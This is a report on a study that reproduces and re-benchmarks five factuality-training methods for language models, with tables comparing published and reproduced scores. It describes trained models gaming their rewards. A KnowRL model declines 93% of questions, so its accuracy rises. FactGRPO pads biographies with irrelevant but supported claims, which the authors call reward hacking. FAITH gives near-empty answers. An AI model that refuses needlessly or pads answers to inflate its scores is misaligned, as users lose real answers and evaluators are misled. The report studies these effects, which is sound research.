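The researchers first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could. None of the published results reproduced in full.

| Method | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in FActScore over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
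| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL: accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH: average gain in precision, without its retrieval stage | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

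FactAlign's released model improved by 2.7 points, but the retrained one did not improve. The retrained model lacked the general-purpose data in the original training mix, and the original paper also found no gain without that data.

KnowRL's score rose because training made the model refuse more often. The released model declined 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10% before training. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but accuracy rose because it covers only attempted questions. KnowRL's reward encourages refusals. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward for answering is 3*p* − 1, which is lower than the reward for declining whenever *p* is below 2/3.

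### The common benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the resulting models with the original on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts for longer answers. The table shows the results for 490 biographies, scored with VeriScore. The last two columns leave out supported claims that a language model marked as irrelevant.

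| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

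No method significantly beat the untrained model, except in two cases on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had higher precision, but only because it answered in a few words and often made no checkable claim. FactGRPO's F1@20 was higher by 0.017, a small fraction of the published improvement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO lost about 18.

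Whether training was online or used fixed preference data made little difference. Most of the differences from the untrained model were already present after the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Later training on scores or preferences changed precision by less than three points.

Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, for example, an early version wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 for precision. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, since FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of such claims.

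The reward allows a model to pad its answers with irrelevant claims, but the training may not have caused the padding. The other methods that wrote long answers had irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of their biographies, so FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies, where FactGRPO lost the least, and by 11 to 15 points on the other long answers, where it lost the most. The untrained model lost 7 and 13 points, so much of the padding was there before training.

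### Changing the evidence, K or the judge

The way the researchers measured factuality often mattered more than the training method:

- **Evidence.** When they checked the biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. The ranking changed too, and FactGRPO became significantly better than the untrained model.
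- **K.** Raising *K* from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. The two values are medians from different groups of models. FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared when *K* went from 20 to 23.
- **Judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. The large losses for FAITH and FactGRPO remained.
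- **Empty answers.** FAITH's precision on the other long-answer prompts was 10% if answers without claims counted as 0, and 78% if the researchers left them out.

Claim splitting also added noise. When the researchers ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Two authors also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the precision figures are probably too low. The relevance filter made a similar error. They confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. The drop of 4 to 15 points is therefore an upper limit.

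### The case for the methods

FactTune's human check is still the best evidence that such training can work. In that check, accuracy rose by 26 points on biographies and 18 on medical questions. FactTune was not among the five methods in the reproduction. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had no human check, but they used different models for training and testing, which makes it less likely that their model had merely adapted to one judge.

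The reproduction also put some methods at a disadvantage. FactGRPO got 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and the researchers adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that this result is weak evidence about the full method. They trained each method only once, and the common benchmark used a single model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model has learned more facts and might benefit more from training on which ones to state.

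FLAME was at a disadvantage on the common benchmark for a different reason. Its central idea is to train a model on its own answers, so that it doesn't learn to make claims beyond its existing knowledge. Amatya and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.1-8B on reused answers from the much larger Llama-2 70B, which is close to a setup that had worked poorly in FLAME's own experiments.
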